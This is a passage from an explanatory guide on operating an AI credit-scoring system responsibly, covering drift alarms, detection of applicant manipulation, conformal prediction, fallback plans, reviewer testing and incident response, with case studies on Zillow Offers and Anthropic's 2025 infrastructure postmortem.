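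du Pisanie and colleagues give a simple example of harmless drift. A new credit provider checks everybody's record for a marketing campaign, so every applicant suddenly has one more credit enquiry and looks riskier. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) describes simulations in which some tests flagged a changed field that the model didn't use and that had no effect on the outcome. Conversely, rising interest rates can make mortgage holders riskier without changing a single entry on their forms.

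When a drift alarm goes off, the lender should investigate the cause rather than retrain the model automatically. If the cause is a broken data feed, retraining would build the fault into the next model.

### Signs of manipulation in live data

The lender now gets applicants' debts from a credit register, but it still relies on employers' letters to show how long applicants have held their current job. Its tree has a cut-off at two years. Suppose that in one month, 160 applicants claim 21–23 months in their job and 240 claim 24–26. If the two groups should be about equal, chance would produce a split this uneven less than once in 10,000 months.

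Honest people also round 22 months up to "two years", so the lender should compare this jump with the one around three years, where the tree has no cut-off, and with figures from before it used the tree. If the jump is unusual, the lender can phone a sample of employers.

Repeated, nearly identical applications are another sign, especially if only one entry changes between a refusal and an approval. To detect them, the lender has to store every attempt. It should also look for devices, bank accounts and wording in letters that are shared across applications, and monitor missing data. An applicant with a low income might block the link to their bank so that the system fills in a typical income. If 12 of a broker's 40 clients have no income data, against a normal rate of 4%, the difference is almost certainly not due to chance.

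A technical fault on the broker's website could produce the same pattern, and two colleagues can honestly submit similar letters. These signals justify asking for more evidence but not refusing anyone outright.

### Flagging uncertain cases with conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns a model's score into a set of plausible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. The system can send a case to an employee when the set contains more than one answer.

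To apply it, the lender takes past loans that it didn't use for training, including 199 that defaulted. It ranks the defaulters by predicted risk and finds the 20th lowest risk, say 2.5%. If a future defaulter is like the past ones, that person is equally likely to take any of the 200 places in the combined ranking. The chance that they rank below the 20th past defaulter is 20 in 200, or 10%. In general, for n past defaulters and an error rate α, the lender uses the predicted risk of the defaulter in place α(n + 1), rounded down, counting from the lowest.

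It also ranks 1,999 borrowers who repaid, this time from highest risk to lowest, and finds that the 200th has a risk of 10%. The system then lists "default" as plausible for any applicant at 2.5% or above, and "repay" for any applicant at 10% or below. An applicant at 1% gets only "repay", one at 14% gets only "default", and one at 6% gets both.

The set has at least a 90% chance of containing the loan's actual outcome, whether that is default or repayment. This holds even for a poor model, which produces more sets containing both answers. But the guarantee is an average over all defaulters and, separately, over all repayers, so for a small group such as self-employed people, the sets may contain the actual outcome much less often than 90% of the time.

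The guarantee requires exchangeability, which means the old and new cases could swap places without changing the probabilities. Suppose interest rates rise, and a quarter of new defaulters are mortgage holders with a predicted risk below 2.5%. The set then contains "default" for at most 75% of defaulters, and the system treats the rest as certain to repay. The lender won't find out until those borrowers default. A rise in the overall default rate alone wouldn't break the guarantee in this version, because it ranks defaulters and repayers separately.

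Conformal prediction has a more basic limitation in lending, where the decision can be clear even when the outcome is uncertain. An applicant with a 5% risk may or may not default, but approving them is profitable on average. If the method returned both answers for half of the 50,000 applicants, reading their applications would cost €150,000 a year, most of it wasted. The lender would do better to refer applicants whose risk is close to 8%. Conformal prediction suits tasks with one correct answer, such as sorting invoices into cost categories.

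### Choosing a fallback

Spain's AESIA advises that a high-risk system should be able to interrupt its operation in a controlled way when its robustness can't be guaranteed, in line with the AI Act's provisions on backup plans. Stopping completely is the safest response to an unexplained fault, but the right fallback depends on what has failed.

| Fallback | Works for | Doesn't work for |
| --- | --- | --- |
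| Refer uncertain cases to an employee | A problem in cases the system can identify | A fault that affects everyone |
| Use a simpler backup model | A missing feed or a failure of the main model | A fault in data that both models use |
| Restore an earlier version | A bad release | A recession, or a fault outside the lender's software |
| Stop automatic decisions | An unexplained or serious fault | Long outages, unless staff can take over |

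Referral works only if the lender has enough staff. If employees can handle 50 applications a day and a fault sends them all 137 that arrive each day, about 600 people will be waiting after a week. A backup model can reduce the queue. For example, the lender could approve people whose debts in the credit register are below €6,000, a group with a 4% default rate in the earlier example, and leave the others to employees. This rule needs no income data, so it works when the link to the banks is down, but it can't be used if the register fails.

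Restoring an earlier version can bring back an old problem. For example, if the lender goes back from version 13 to version 12, it has to separately keep the rule for self-employed applicants with missing incomes.

The lender should decide in advance which signals trigger each fallback and who may stop the system, including at weekends. It should also rehearse switching to each fallback, because an untested one may fail when it is needed.

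### Zillow's home-buying losses

In 2018, the American property website Zillow started a business called Zillow Offers, which bought, renovated and resold homes. On 2 November 2021 it announced that it would close the business and cut about a quarter of its staff. Zillow Group (2021) wrote down the value of its homes by about $304 million for the third quarter, because it had paid more than it now expected to sell them for. It expected another $240–265 million of losses in the fourth quarter.

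Forecasting was part of the cause. Zillow's chief executive, Rich Barton, said that home prices were far more unpredictable than the company had anticipated. But a forecast error costs more when a company buys more based on it, and Michigan Public (2021) reports that Zillow bought 9,680 homes in the quarter and sold only 3,032. Zillow also attributed its lower than expected revenue to limited capacity for renovating and reselling homes. According to Fortune (2021), Barton told investors that the business could be consistently profitable only at a large scale, which would take too much capital and make earnings too volatile.

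Investors who sued the company allege a further cause, according to court orders in the appendix to a petition by Zillow Group (2026). To catch up with competitors, Zillow allegedly let purchasing managers raise the algorithm's offers by up to 7%, and the number of purchases more than doubled in one quarter. It allegedly also cut contractors' rates, so that many turned down work and unsold homes piled up. No court has decided whether this is true. A trial is due in September 2027, according to Law360's *Jaeger v. Zillow Group Inc et al*.

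According to the complaint, Zillow overpaid for nearly 18,000 homes and faced write-downs of up to $569 million, or about $32,000 per home. The homes it sold in the third quarter brought in about $387,000 each. If managers had added the full 7% alleged to every home, the increase would have been roughly $27,000 per home, so their decisions could account for most of the loss. The average increase isn't public, though, so this rough calculation can't show how much of the loss came from the model.

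The danger for a lender is expanding before it knows how its earlier loans have performed. If a new model underestimates every borrower's risk by two percentage points, the lender earns €100 less per loan than it expects. By the time its first loans reach 12 months, it may have made 30,000 loans, for a total shortfall of €3 million. Limiting the new model to 10,000 loans in its first year would keep the shortfall to €1 million, whatever caused the error.

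### Faults that Anthropic's evaluations missed

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three overlapping faults in the systems that run its Claude models. The models themselves hadn't changed. From 5 August 2025, one fault sent about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer texts, and the answers got worse. On 29 August, a routine change in how the company spread requests across servers made this more common. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the fault affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. Follow-up requests tended to go to the same wrong server, so some users had repeated problems while others noticed nothing.

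The second fault, introduced on 25 August, occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. The third came from new code for choosing the next word. Engineers had removed an old workaround because they thought they had fixed the underlying problem. But the workaround had been hiding another bug, which sometimes discarded the most probable word, so the same request could work once and fail the next time.

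Anthropic ran standard tests, had engineers make spot checks and released changes to small groups first, but none of this caught the faults. The company says its evaluations were too noisy and Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes. Its privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. Users noticed the faults, but their early complaints looked like the usual variation in feedback.

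Suppose a fault in one type of server affects 0.8% of requests and spoils half of those answers. If the model normally gets 90% right, its overall accuracy falls by less than half a percentage point. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 0.4-point drop at the 5% significance level, a company would need about 88,000 test questions before the fault and as many after it. If it tested each type of server separately, accuracy on the faulty type would fall to about 45%, and a few dozen questions would be enough to detect the problem. A lender can likewise compare results by website, software version and data supplier rather than rely on one overall figure.

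Anthropic corrected the routing, starting on 4 September, and restored earlier versions of the code behind the other two faults. It couldn't reproduce the third fault on Sonnet 4 but undid the change there too, a sensible precaution when the old code is easy to restore. It then added a test for unexpected characters and said it would run quality tests continuously on its live systems. Complaints later resumed, and in April 2026 Fortune (2026) reported another postmortem and a user backlash over the performance of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

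### Can people catch the model's mistakes?

Human review worked poorly in these cases. Anthropic's engineers missed faults in their spot checks, and Zillow's managers allegedly made the algorithm's offers worse. The European bank's loan officers worked around the system instead of correcting it. These cases don't show how often a careful reviewer catches an error, so the lender has to test its own staff.

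A lender can test the people who review its AI system's decisions by mixing 100 old applications with known mistakes into their normal work. If the reviewers catch 60, their true detection rate is probably between 50% and 70%. The lender also needs to know how often they overturn correct decisions.

Suppose reviewers correct 60% of the system's wrong decisions but overturn 5% of its right ones. If the system is wrong in 20 of 1,000 cases, they correct 12 decisions and spoil 49, so the review does harm overall. If the lender sends them only difficult cases, and the system is wrong in 300 of 1,000, they correct 180 and spoil 35, which is a large improvement. Reviewers should also record their own view before they see the model's, so that they don't just agree with it.

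### After an incident

Suppose the credit register stops including one bank's loans on 3 March. Some applicants' debts now look smaller than they are, but the average debt hardly changes, and the lender doesn't notice until 17 March.

To contain the damage first, the lender can keep approving people automatically if they would still qualify with an extra €10,000 of debt, and hold the other approvals until the register is complete. Restoring an earlier version wouldn't help, because the lender still couldn't tell which applicants have loans at that bank. The lender should also save the logs and faulty data before anyone repairs them.

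Next, the lender has to find the affected decisions. It should get the start date from the register's records, since the fault may have begun well before anyone noticed. About 1,900 people applied in those two weeks. If the lender saved the exact inputs and software version behind each decision, it can obtain the correct debts, replace only those figures and rerun the applications. If 60 approvals turn into refusals, with an average risk of 12%, the expected loss on them is €12,000.

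The lender can then reassess the applicants it hasn't paid yet and contact the other borrowers early to offer help with repayments, without penalising them for its own mistake. If a fault led it to refuse people wrongly, it should write to them with a new decision instead of waiting for them to complain. It also has to correct the debts in its training data and in any copies it has passed on. This can take longer than fixing the software, as Equifax found when it spent months removing duplicate entries.

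Finally, the lender adds the failure to its tests. It keeps the faulty register data and uses it to test every new version, the backup model and any older version it might restore. It should also test similar faults, such as a different bank's loans going missing or appearing twice. In the live system, it can run a daily count of each bank's loans in the register data, which would have revealed this fault on 3 March.
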